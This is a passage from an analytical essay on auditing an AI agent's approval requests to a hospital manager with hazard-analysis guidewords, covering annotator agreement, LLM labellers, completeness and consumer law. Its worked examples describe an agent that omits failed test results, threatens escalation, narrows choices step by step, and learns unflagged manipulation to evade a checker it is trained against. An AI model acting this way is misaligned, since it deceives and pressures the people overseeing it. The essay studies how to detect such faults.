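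An analyst could easily approve all three messages. Monday's contains every result available at the time, Wednesday's makes no request and gives the location of the evidence, and Friday's lists all the recipient's options without pressure. But if the recipient has been too busy to open the log, the only result she has read by Friday is that all the adult records passed.

To find this fault, the analyst writes an intended message for the moment of decision and treats everything the recipient has received by then as one long message, to which PART ONLY applies. Some of Guiochet's guidewords apply to a set of messages in the same way. "Part of" can mean that only some of the messages are sent, and "reverse" can mean that they arrive in the opposite order.

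An agent can also increase the time lost by refusing, one step at a time. It might ask first to copy the adult records, then to send new bookings to the new database, and finally to make the switch. Suppose each request is accurate and the first two steps are safe, but refusing the third would mean spending six hours undoing them, on top of the hour lost by waiting. With the earlier figure of 20 hours for a failed switch, the confidence she needs before approving falls from 95 per cent to 1 − 7/20, or 65 per cent. She may now be right to approve a fix with an 85 per cent chance of working, although she would have been wrong to do so at the start of the week. The fault lies in the earlier requests, because the agent did not tell her that they would narrow her choice. A suitable constraint would require the agent to say, before each step, how long it would take to undo.

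### How the analysis goes wrong

After fifty prompts, an analyst may start writing "none" without thinking, or copying the cause from the row above. One safeguard is to require a sample sentence in every row. To write "none" under MISATTRIBUTED, the analyst would have to think of a false attribution the agent might make, then explain why it doesn't occur in the message.

A single sentence may fit several guidewords. "Approve by six, or the team's four evenings will have been for nothing" fits TOO URGENT and TOO EMOTIVE, and arguably COSTLY TO REFUSE. Counting labels would make this sentence look three times as bad as the omission of the failed children's records. Guiochet found similar duplication in the walking-aid project, where the analyst identified a fall caused by the robot 51 times from its task descriptions and 37 times from its messages. He does not consider this a problem, because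 the aim is to find the hazards, whichever guideword leads to them. The project's final list had only 16 hazards. Message analysts should likewise group their rows by hazard before counting them.

Analysts may also guess severity from the tone. A threat sounds worse than "188 of the 200 test imports passed", but the manager might laugh at the threat and believe the misleading total. It helps to fill in the effect on her decision first and then have a colleague rate the severity from that column alone.

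A lack of facts is harder to overcome. Someone who has only the agent's draft can't know that all the failures were among the children's records, and will write "none" under PART ONLY in good faith. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* by listing only techniques that a reader can recognise without outside information. They left out "card stacking", the selection of facts that favour one side, because annotators would have had to compare each article with other sources. An analyst of AI messages must check for omissions, which may be the most harmful fault, and so needs the test log or a colleague who knows its contents.

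The same researchers decided against hiring members of the public to label the articles. In early trials, the average annotator was unlikely to recognise obvious propaganda that agreed with her own views. A developer convinced that the new database is ready might have similar trouble with the agent's request.

### Whether people apply such labels alike

Nobody has tested whether analysts agree when they use the working list. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who had people label propaganda and manipulation with lists of about the same length. Some of their labels closely resemble guidewords. For example, "black-and-white fallacy", which means presenting two options as the only ones, matches CHOICE NARROWED, and "red herring" matches OFF THE POINT.

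For the 2019 study, professional annotators looked for 18 techniques in 451 news articles. Two annotators read each article separately, then met with a third person to agree on the final annotations. The work took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes an article. The 2020 competition used these articles and 90 more. *ProBel* (2026) extends the approach to 23 techniques in Arabic and English.

Other researchers have studied shorter texts. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) covers posts that mix languages. For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues had 17 students label 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, with three students labelling each one. The students decided whether the dialogue was manipulative and, if so, chose up to three of 11 techniques. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled conversations among several people.

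The table shows how well annotators agreed with each other, or with the final labels. In every row, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The studies use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | Year | What annotators looked for | Agreement with each other | Agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | 2019 | 18 techniques in news | 0.24 and 0.28 (two pairs) | 0.39 to 0.74 |
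| Da San Martino and colleagues | 2020 | The same, later reduced to 14 | Not given | About 0.6 |
| *ProBel* | 2026 | 23 techniques in news | Not given | 0.546 (Arabic), 0.535 (English) |
| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* | 2023 | Techniques in posts | 0.76 | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Whether a dialogue is manipulative | 0.596 | Not given |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | 2025 | Manipulation in group conversations | 0.429 | Not given |

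Agreement with the final labels is higher partly because the annotators helped produce those labels. The low figures from 2019 are a better guide to how much two analysts agree when they work alone.

The annotators disagreed mostly because one marked a passage that the other had not. They seldom gave the same passage different labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and compared only which passages each annotator had marked, agreement rose only slightly, to 0.30 and 0.34. After discussion, the annotators kept 53 per cent of the passages that only one of them had marked, so many of these were valid.

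The posts that mix languages are an encouraging exception, but their annotators may have had an easier task. Most of the labels were for emotionally loaded language, name-calling and smears. The annotators recorded only four cases of "bandwagon", the argument that everyone else is doing something, so the overall figure is almost no evidence of agreement on rare techniques.

All three students agreed on whether a film dialogue was manipulative for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 73 per cent. They unanimously considered 2,016 manipulative, but for about one in eight of these, no two students chose the same technique. The students in *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming relatively easy to recognise, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Analysts might similarly agree more readily about the threat to tell the director than about a politely worded request that conceals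 something.

*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) suggests a way to improve agreement. Three people labelled tweets with a broad category and then a narrower one. They agreed moderately on the broad categories and less on the narrow ones, but they agreed much more on the narrow ones when they had already agreed on the broad one. Analysts could therefore decide whether a fault concerns a false belief, misplaced confidence or pressure before choosing a guideword.

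*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) reports on 51 annotators in six teams, who competed partly on the quality of their guidelines. Agreement on propaganda averaged more than 21 percentage points higher within teams than between them. Shared training evidently improves agreement, but it may also teach a team its own habits. Two suppliers could therefore each report excellent agreement among their analysts while using TOO EMOTIVE to mean different things.

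None of these annotators had an intended message to compare the text with. Having one might make PART ONLY easier to agree on than any propaganda technique, because the analyst can check the facts one by one. It would help less with emotion or implication. Liang and colleagues studied sales talk from Llama, which is closer to the messages considered here, and found that people's agreement about paltering and similar faults was barely better than chance.

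### When a language model does the labelling

A language model could work through all 64 prompts in minutes, but the models tested so far have often raised far too many false alarms. Wang and colleagues gave three models the 899 film dialogues that all three students had judged harmless. GPT-4 Turbo called 312 of them manipulative, the larger version of Llama 2 called 879 manipulative, and the smaller version 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT models tended to mistake swearing and general rudeness for manipulation, much as a human analyst might guess severity from tone.

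GPT-4 Turbo also missed about a third of the manipulative dialogues. Its overall accuracy was 65.7 per cent, lower than the roughly 69 per cent a program would score by always answering "manipulative". Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised its accuracy to 72.4 per cent. The model was even worse at naming techniques. It recognised seven of every eight cases of "playing the victim", but only about one in eighteen of the dialogues it labelled that way were actually examples of it.

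*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) compared people with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a task very close to the analyst's. It divided Grice's maxims into nine assumptions, such as that an answer is relevant or that the speaker has enough evidence for it. In one scene, somebody asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went and is told, "Alex sang a song." The 86 people whose answers were included usually said that a reply violated none of the assumptions they saw. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always reported a violation, even for plain replies such as "Alex performed really well."

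The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The model had to say whether "we" should doubt an assumption, and the researchers noticed during development that asking whether the assumption was true produced different results. An analyst who uses a model should therefore ask each question both ways and distrust any answer that changes. The researchers also point out that they divided the maxim of Manner into four assumptions and the others into one or two, which may explain why both people and the model reported many violations of Manner. The working list has the same bias, with three guidewords for selection and one for false assertions, so a simple count would make selection look like the agent's main weakness.

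GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at suggesting what a speaker might have meant. In a separate test, 108 people rated its suggestions about as natural as interpretations written by the researchers. Most of these participants failed an attention check, but the results looked similar without them. This suggests that a model could usefully propose false conclusions the manager might draw, leaving a person to decide which are plausible. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo are both old, and a current model might judge better as well.

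Safety engineers have also tried using models to write whole worksheets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same diagram of pipes and instruments. The models' worksheets closely resembled one prepared by experts, with similarity scores above 86 per cent. But only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid, and the models relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. A model, like an exhausted analyst, can therefore fill every cell with plausible entries, many of which are wrong.

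Reported results for STPA are better, but the judges were evidently generous. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft's brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They also accepted 49 of 50 loss scenarios as useful, although 22 of those scenarios concerned hazards from unrelated systems that the researchers had included in the prompt. One was about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. GPT-4o may also have seen the brake example in training, since it came from the published *STPA Handbook*.

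Other researchers have been more cautious. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced without help. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had experts review a model's analysis of a portable water plant. They present such models as support for the early stages of an analysis. None of these studies asked a model to examine messages for people.

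### A pass-or-fail test or a prompt for discussion

If developers let the agent send only messages that pass all sixteen guidewords, even a careful analyst could block more than half of the harmless ones. Suppose she wrongly objects to a harmless message 5 per cent of the time under each guideword, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that the message passes all sixteen is then 0.95 to the power of 16, or 44 per cent. The developers would probably respond by ignoring her or by training the agent to avoid whatever words she dislikes.

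Requiring two analysts to agree would reduce the false alarms but let more faults through. If each independently notices half the real faults, their findings will overlap on only a quarter of them. But if they discuss everything that either has marked, they will consider three-quarters. The annotators of the 2019 articles did much the same when they met to discuss the passages that only one of them had marked. Low agreement is therefore a serious weakness when a fault counts only if both analysts mark it, but it can be an advantage when they discuss every mark, as long as they work separately first and have time to discard the false alarms.

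The constraints are better suited to a pass-or-fail test. Anyone can check whether a message that gives a deadline also gives the next available slot, whereas deciding whether the message is TOO URGENT takes judgement. Before relying on a constraint, the developers should have two people apply it separately to the same 50 requests, and reword it if the two often disagree. Some constraints will never be precise enough. If the analysts cannot reword "the fear should be in proportion to the danger" so that two people apply it the same way, they should leave it as a question for discussion.

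## Whether any list can be complete

Suppose two analysts have tried all sixteen guidewords, discussed every mark and written their constraints. They will still want to know what they have missed. That depends partly on what they mean by a complete list, because the word has at least three senses:

- A list is logically complete if every possible fault falls under some entry.
- It covers the known cases if every fault that people have already recorded fits a named entry.
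- It is complete in use if analysts who apply it find every hazard.

The guideword OTHER makes the working list logically complete, because any fault that fits none of the fifteen named guidewords belongs under OTHER. But a list containing only OTHER would also be logically complete, so this kind of completeness isn't evidence that a list is good.

An analyst can check whether the list covers the known cases by comparing it with other catalogues. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues. Seven match a named guideword at least roughly, and only maligning other people falls under OTHER. The surgeon who quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate and the request that goes to the wrong person also fall under OTHER. The analyst could add a guideword for each of these, but the list would cover the known cases only until somebody recorded a new one. Older lists keep changing for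 this reason. The Safety-Critical Systems Club has recently added properties to its guidance, and propaganda researchers have used 18, 14 and 23 labels in successive projects.

OTHER does little to make a list complete in practice, because an analyst has to think of a fault before filing it there, whereas PART ONLY prompts the analyst to look for a missing fact. OTHER is more useful as a record, because if several entries under it describe the same kind of fault, that kind probably needs its own guideword.

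### Why STPA's four types leave no gap

STPA seems to offer a stronger guarantee, since the *STPA Handbook* calls the method's four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) explains the reasoning most clearly. It describes every hazardous command using the first four parts of an STPA entry. For example, a computer (the controller) provides (the type) the command to open a train's doors (the control action) while the train is moving (the context).

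Thomas uses only two types, "provided" and "not provided", because the context can express timing. Opening the doors too early, for example, is the same as opening them while the train is moving. Duration needs no type either, because "stop opening the doors" is a separate command that the computer can give in the wrong context. The two types cover every case, since a controller either gives a command or does not. The *Handbook* divides the same cases into four types. One of them, "giving it causes the hazard", covers every harmful command whose timing and duration are right, so it serves much the same purpose as OTHER.

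The finer division still helps people notice things. Early applications of STPA did not include the category "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed unsafe commands that nobody had found before.

Thomas also shows how a computer could generate the candidates. Engineers supply the hazards, the controllers, the commands, the variables that matter and the values each variable can take. For the doors, the variables might be whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. Each has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Pairing each context with each of the two types gives 16 candidates for the "open" command. The engineers then delete the harmless ones. Thomas says they never need to add any, because the candidates must already include every hazardous command.

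That guarantee depends on what the engineers supply. One of the train's hazards is that the doors close on a passenger. If nobody lists the state of the doorway as a variable, the computer will never generate the case in which somebody is trapped and the doors fail to reopen. The list of hazards matters just as much. Thomas marks doors that stay shut at a platform during a routine stop as "not hazardous" because the listed hazards concern injury and escape. If the engineers had also listed inconvenience, the same event would count as hazardous.

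The difficulty is greater for messages. In the hospital case, the four parts might be the agent, "provided", "request for approval" and "while some children's records fail to import". These parts describe both an honest request and one that contains "All 200 imports passed". To tell the two apart, the analyst has to add a variable for the message's content and list its values. Thomas can list two values for the train's motion, moving and stopped, but the analyst would need values for content such as "false", "partial" and "too sure", which are themselves guidewords. The proof therefore can't replace the working list, because it starts from a list of that kind.

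It is harder to make a complete list of the causes of an unsafe command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes. The controller may decide badly although its information is right, its information may be wrong, the command may go wrong on its way to the process, or the process may behave wrongly although the command arrives. He suggests that such a structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. But his list of common causes within the class of bad decisions is open-ended, since the last of its seven entries is "Etc." In his later tutorial, the quick way to fill in the details is to ask people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes in one real project.

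Thomas reports that in every trial over eight years, the new procedure found causes that analysts had previously overlooked. This is limited evidence that it works well, because he developed it himself and does not say how many causes there were. It is better evidence that analysts using the older procedure could miss causes even though they already had the four "provably complete" types.

### Dividing faults by what the reader believes

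An analyst could instead try to make the list complete by working through the possible effects on the reader's beliefs, as Chisholm and Feehan do with their eight forms of deception. Before reading the message, the manager may believe a true statement such as "Children's records often fail to import", have no view on it or believe it is false. The same three possibilities exist afterwards, which makes nine combinations.

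| Before the message | Afterwards she believes the truth | Afterwards she has no view | Afterwards she believes a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the truth | No harm | She loses a true belief | She swaps a true belief for a false one |
| She has no view | No harm | She fails to learn the truth | She gains a false belief |
| She believes a falsehood | No harm | She drops the falsehood but does not learn the truth | She keeps the false belief |

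This table has no gaps, even without an "other" column, but it treats belief as all or nothing, so it would miss a message that raised her confidence in the technician's fix from 85 to 99 per cent. This is easy to correct, because her confidence can only rise, fall or stay the same, and the analyst can ask whether it ends up above, below or equal to the level the evidence warrants.

The table does not cover pressure. The threat to tell the director can work on a manager whose beliefs are all in the "no harm" column, so no division of beliefs, however fine, can include it.

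The analyst could add a second division for costs and a third for the options open to the manager, since the agent can also remove an option. These divisions would still not account for a manager who approves against her better judgement because she is tired of reminders. Each division is complete for one account of how people decide, and nobody has shown that such an account includes everything that influences a decision.

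### Arguments against completeness in use

Grice accepted that an implicature can be indeterminate, because several explanations may fit a speaker's words and the list of explanations may be open. If the agent writes "The adult records went through without trouble", the manager may infer that the children's records failed, that nobody has tested them, or that there is nothing else to report. A colleague might infer something else, so an analyst can't list every inference in advance.

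This is a real limit, but the analyst can work around much of it. The manager has only four options, and the dangerous one is to approve tonight. The analyst can start by asking what the manager would have to believe to do that, then look for anything in the message that encourages that belief. This still takes imagination, but it is a much smaller task than searching through everything the sentence might suggest.

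The choice of parameters is open too. Guiochet took his from the formal definition of UML, which specifies the elements of a message in a diagram, so he could go through them one at a time. English has no definition that lists everything in a message that can affect a reader. The eight parameters suggested for the hospital leave out the recipient and the appearance of the message. A green tick beside "188 of 200 imports passed" may reassure the manager more than any sentence. Even Guiochet's diagrams omit some conditions that matter, such as the lighting in the room when a robot helps a patient to stand.

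Faults can also combine. Paul Baybutt, founder of the process-safety consultancy Primatech, published a critique of HAZOP in 2015. Primatech's summary of it lists the treatment of multiple, compound and repeated deviations among the method's weaknesses. The manager's decision about the technician's fix shows how two small faults can together have an effect that neither has alone. As before, the evidence warrants 85 per cent confidence and she should approve only above 95. Suppose one sentence makes her slightly too confident, and another makes her think that waiting would take 2.5 hours instead of 1.

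| Faults in the message | Her confidence | Confidence she thinks she needs | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% | Waits |
| Slightly too sure | 90% | 95% | Waits |
| Slightly too urgent | 85% | 87.5% | Waits |
| Both | 90% | 87.5% | Approves |

An analyst who judged each sentence separately might record two harmless faults. But checking every combination soon becomes impractical. The hospital agent's 64 prompts form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. At a minute each, the pairs would take about 34 hours and the groups of three nearly 700. It is more practical to reread the whole message at the end and ask what the manager would decide. For faults that build up over several messages, the analyst can do the same with all the messages received so far.

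A fixed list may also stop working once developers train an agent against it. If they reward the agent for approvals and penalise it whenever a checker marks a listed fault, training will favour whatever gets approvals without being marked. Suppose the agent used to get 100 unsafe approvals a year, 90 through listed faults and 10 by chatting with managers for weeks until they stopped checking its work. If training eliminates the 90 but the agent regains 45 by being friendlier, 55 unsafe approvals will remain, and the checker will mark none of the messages that led to them.

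Those figures are invented, and the effect should be weaker if people use the list only to review messages, not to train the agent. Developers who do train against it can notice the problem by counting unsafe approvals as well as marks, and by keeping some guidewords out of training so that auditors have a test the agent has not adapted to.

### Whether guidewords need only prompt ideas

Defenders of guidewords can reply that nobody should expect a list to contain every hazard. Guiochet sees guidewords as a way to stimulate imaginative ideas and start a discussion. On this view, making people think matters more than keeping the list tidy. Guiochet thinks it is impossible to prove formally that a list is sufficient, and relies on how well his own worked in three projects. He also keeps guidewords that one of his analysts never used, because they might apply to another robot.

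An example from air traffic control supports him. Thomas describes a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events could lead to an accident, for a real collision-avoidance system. The engineers had considered that the warning might not appear on the controller's screen and that the controller might take it for a false alarm. They left out the possibility that the controller might not see a warning that did appear. A fault tree has no standard prompts, so they had to rely on what came to mind. An analyst with the guideword BURIED would have had a good chance of thinking of the missing case.

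Guiochet's own comparison had a similar result. Before his team used guidewords on the robot that helps patients to walk, a safety analyst and several robotics experts had found six hazards in a workshop. The analyst who used guidewords found the same six and ten more, including the danger of the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The guidewords may not explain the whole difference, because that analyst also had detailed diagrams of how people would use the robot.

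If a guideword works only by prompting ideas, though, a study's findings depend on who takes part. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and state that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness. They name the quality of human imagination as one of the difficulties. They also argue that only a system approach can provide completeness. This seems too hopeful, since STPA is a system approach and its users had overlooked the causes that Thomas's newer procedure found.

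Other critics think the method itself misdirects people. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other tools of its generation rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Primatech's list of Baybutt's criticisms includes the limitations of guidewords, the lack of guidance on finding causes, and the difficulty of concentrating on a particular type of hazard. The last criticism matters when analyzing messages, because someone who works through all sixteen guidewords in order will give UNCLEAR as much time as PART ONLY, although omissions are probably the greater danger.

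In *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, Baybutt (2003) notes that accidents still happen despite the many studies companies have done since the United States issued its process safety standard in 1992. This alone does not show that the studies missed the hazards. A company may have found a hazard and done nothing about it, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the studies. But a later Baybutt article, summarised by Primatech, identifies three influences on completeness: the limits of the method, the behaviour of the team, and poor quality control, such as incompetent members or too few resources. Primatech warns that studies may be "seriously deficient" because few people recognise these effects. Only the limits of the method concern the list, so better guidewords could not make up for a hurried or unimaginative team.

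### Estimating what two analysts missed

Analysts can't count the hazards they missed, but they can sometimes estimate the number. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one analyst finds 24 hazards in the hospital agent's messages, another finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different hazards. The second analyst found 16 of the first one's 24, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the hazards there are, then her 20 are two-thirds of the total, which is therefore 30. In general, the estimate is

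*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each analyst found and *m* is the number they share. Here it gives 24 × 20 / 16 = 30, so two hazards remain beyond the 28.

With numbers this small, the usual margin of error puts the total anywhere from the 28 already found to about 33. The estimate also depends on which entries the analysts decide describe the same hazard. If they had matched only 12 entries instead of 16, they would have counted 32 hazards and estimated a total of 40, leaving eight to find. They should therefore match entries by hazard, not by guideword.

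The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second analyst's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the first one found it. Two analysts with the same list will tend to find and miss the same hazards. The table shows three situations that would each be expected to produce lists of 24 and 20 hazards with 16 in common.

| Situation | Hazards in all | Hazards missed |
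|---|---|---|
| The first analyst has an 80% chance of finding any hazard and the second a 67% chance | 30 | 2 |
| The same, plus 10 hazards that no guideword suggests to either of them | 40 | 12 |
| 15 obvious hazards that both always find, and 45 subtle ones, of which the first finds 20% and the second 11% | 60 | 32 |

The formula gives 30 every time, even if the second situation includes a thousand hazards that no guideword suggests. Capture-recapture can therefore indicate how thoroughly two people have searched for the hazards their list suggests, but it can't detect a blind spot they share.

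Guiochet's figures for the walking robot can be used to test such an estimate, although he did not use them this way. The analyst found 14 hazards from descriptions of the robot's tasks and 13 from diagrams of its messages, with 11 in common. That gives an estimated total of 16.5 hazards, and the analyst had found 16. A third search, based on the robot's operating modes, found nothing new. These results do not show that the list was complete, because one analyst did all three searches with similar guidewords, and the method deliberately leaves out hazards such as electrocution, so repeating it would never have found one.

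The estimate means more if the second search does not depend on the list. One analyst could use the guidewords while a colleague read past complaints or asked several hospital managers what they had concluded from real messages. Someone who had never seen the list could also plant ten faults in a set of messages. It would be encouraging if the analyst with the list found nine of them, but if she found only four, the developers would know that the list had a gap and could use the six missed faults to write new guidewords.

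If the two analysts divide the work, so that one concentrates on false beliefs and the other on pressure, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimate will instead be too high. This is safer than an estimate that is too low, because it leads the analysts to look again.

### How the law deals with incomplete lists

Lawmakers have the same problem, since traders can invent new ways to mislead and pressure people. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 addresses it with three layers of rules. An annex lists practices that are always unfair. More general articles ban misleading and aggressive practices. As a fallback, a general clause bans any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

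Several of the banned practices correspond closely to guidewords.

| Guideword | Practice on the EU's list |
|---|---|
| BURIED | Showing paid advertisements in search results without clearly saying so |
| MISATTRIBUTED | Claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not |
| TOO URGENT | Falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, to get an immediate decision |
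| TOO OFTEN | Making persistent and unwanted approaches by telephone, email or similar means |
| TOO EMOTIVE | Telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if he does not buy |
| CHOICE NARROWED | Giving the impression that a consumer cannot leave until he has signed a contract |

The general articles fill many of the gaps. A trader can mislead through overall presentation even if the information is correct, which is close to IMPLIES FALSE. Leaving out material information, or providing it unclearly or too late, also counts as misleading.

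The list has grown since 2005, when it had 31 entries. A 2019 directive added four, including two on fake reviews. A 2024 directive added twelve, mostly about environmental claims and how long products last, which apply from 27 September 2026. The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, among other things. The broader bans could already cover fake reviews before 2019, even though the list left them out. Adding a practice to the list means authorities no longer have to show how it would affect an average consumer.

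When no entry on the list fits, somebody has to judge the case. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together. The court accepted that biases in thinking can impair an average consumer's decision, but held that this kind of framing is not always unfair, so national authorities have to look at the facts each time. An analyst who files the surgeon's survival rate under OTHER has to do the same.

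American law relies more on the general standard. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing them. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. This test does not refer to intention. Pressure usually has to meet the separate test for unfairness, which requires that the practice cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

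The commission adds rules on particular practices, but courts can overturn them. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down its "click-to-cancel" rule because the commission had skipped a procedural step. The rule would have required companies to make ending a subscription as easy as starting one. Two months later, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. The commission did not need the click-to-cancel rule for that case because it had sued under the general ban and an older statute on online subscriptions.

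Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the hospital case. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the technique's objective or its effect, but the word "purposefully" leaves it arguable whether the ban covers an agent that picked up its methods in training. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

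Unlike the consumer directive, Article 5 of the AI Act has no general clause to cover practices missing from its list. But it leaves other EU law in force, so the directive can still apply to a chatbot that misleads shoppers. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The directive would not help the hospital manager, because she is acting for an employer rather than as a consumer. The AI Act might, since it protects people in general and counts harm to somebody else, such as a child who misses treatment. It would not, however, apply to a message that only wasted two hours of the hospital's staff time.

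An analyst should not copy these thresholds, which help courts decide whom to punish, but the layered arrangement is worth copying. The general clause gives a judge a test for unlisted practices, whereas OTHER gives an analyst nothing to look for. The analyst can fix this by adding a question to OTHER: "What else in these messages could leave her believing something the evidence does not support, or less free to choose than she should be?" This question takes longer to answer than the one for TOO OFTEN, and analysts are more likely to disagree about it, so it works best at the end, after they have recorded the named faults.
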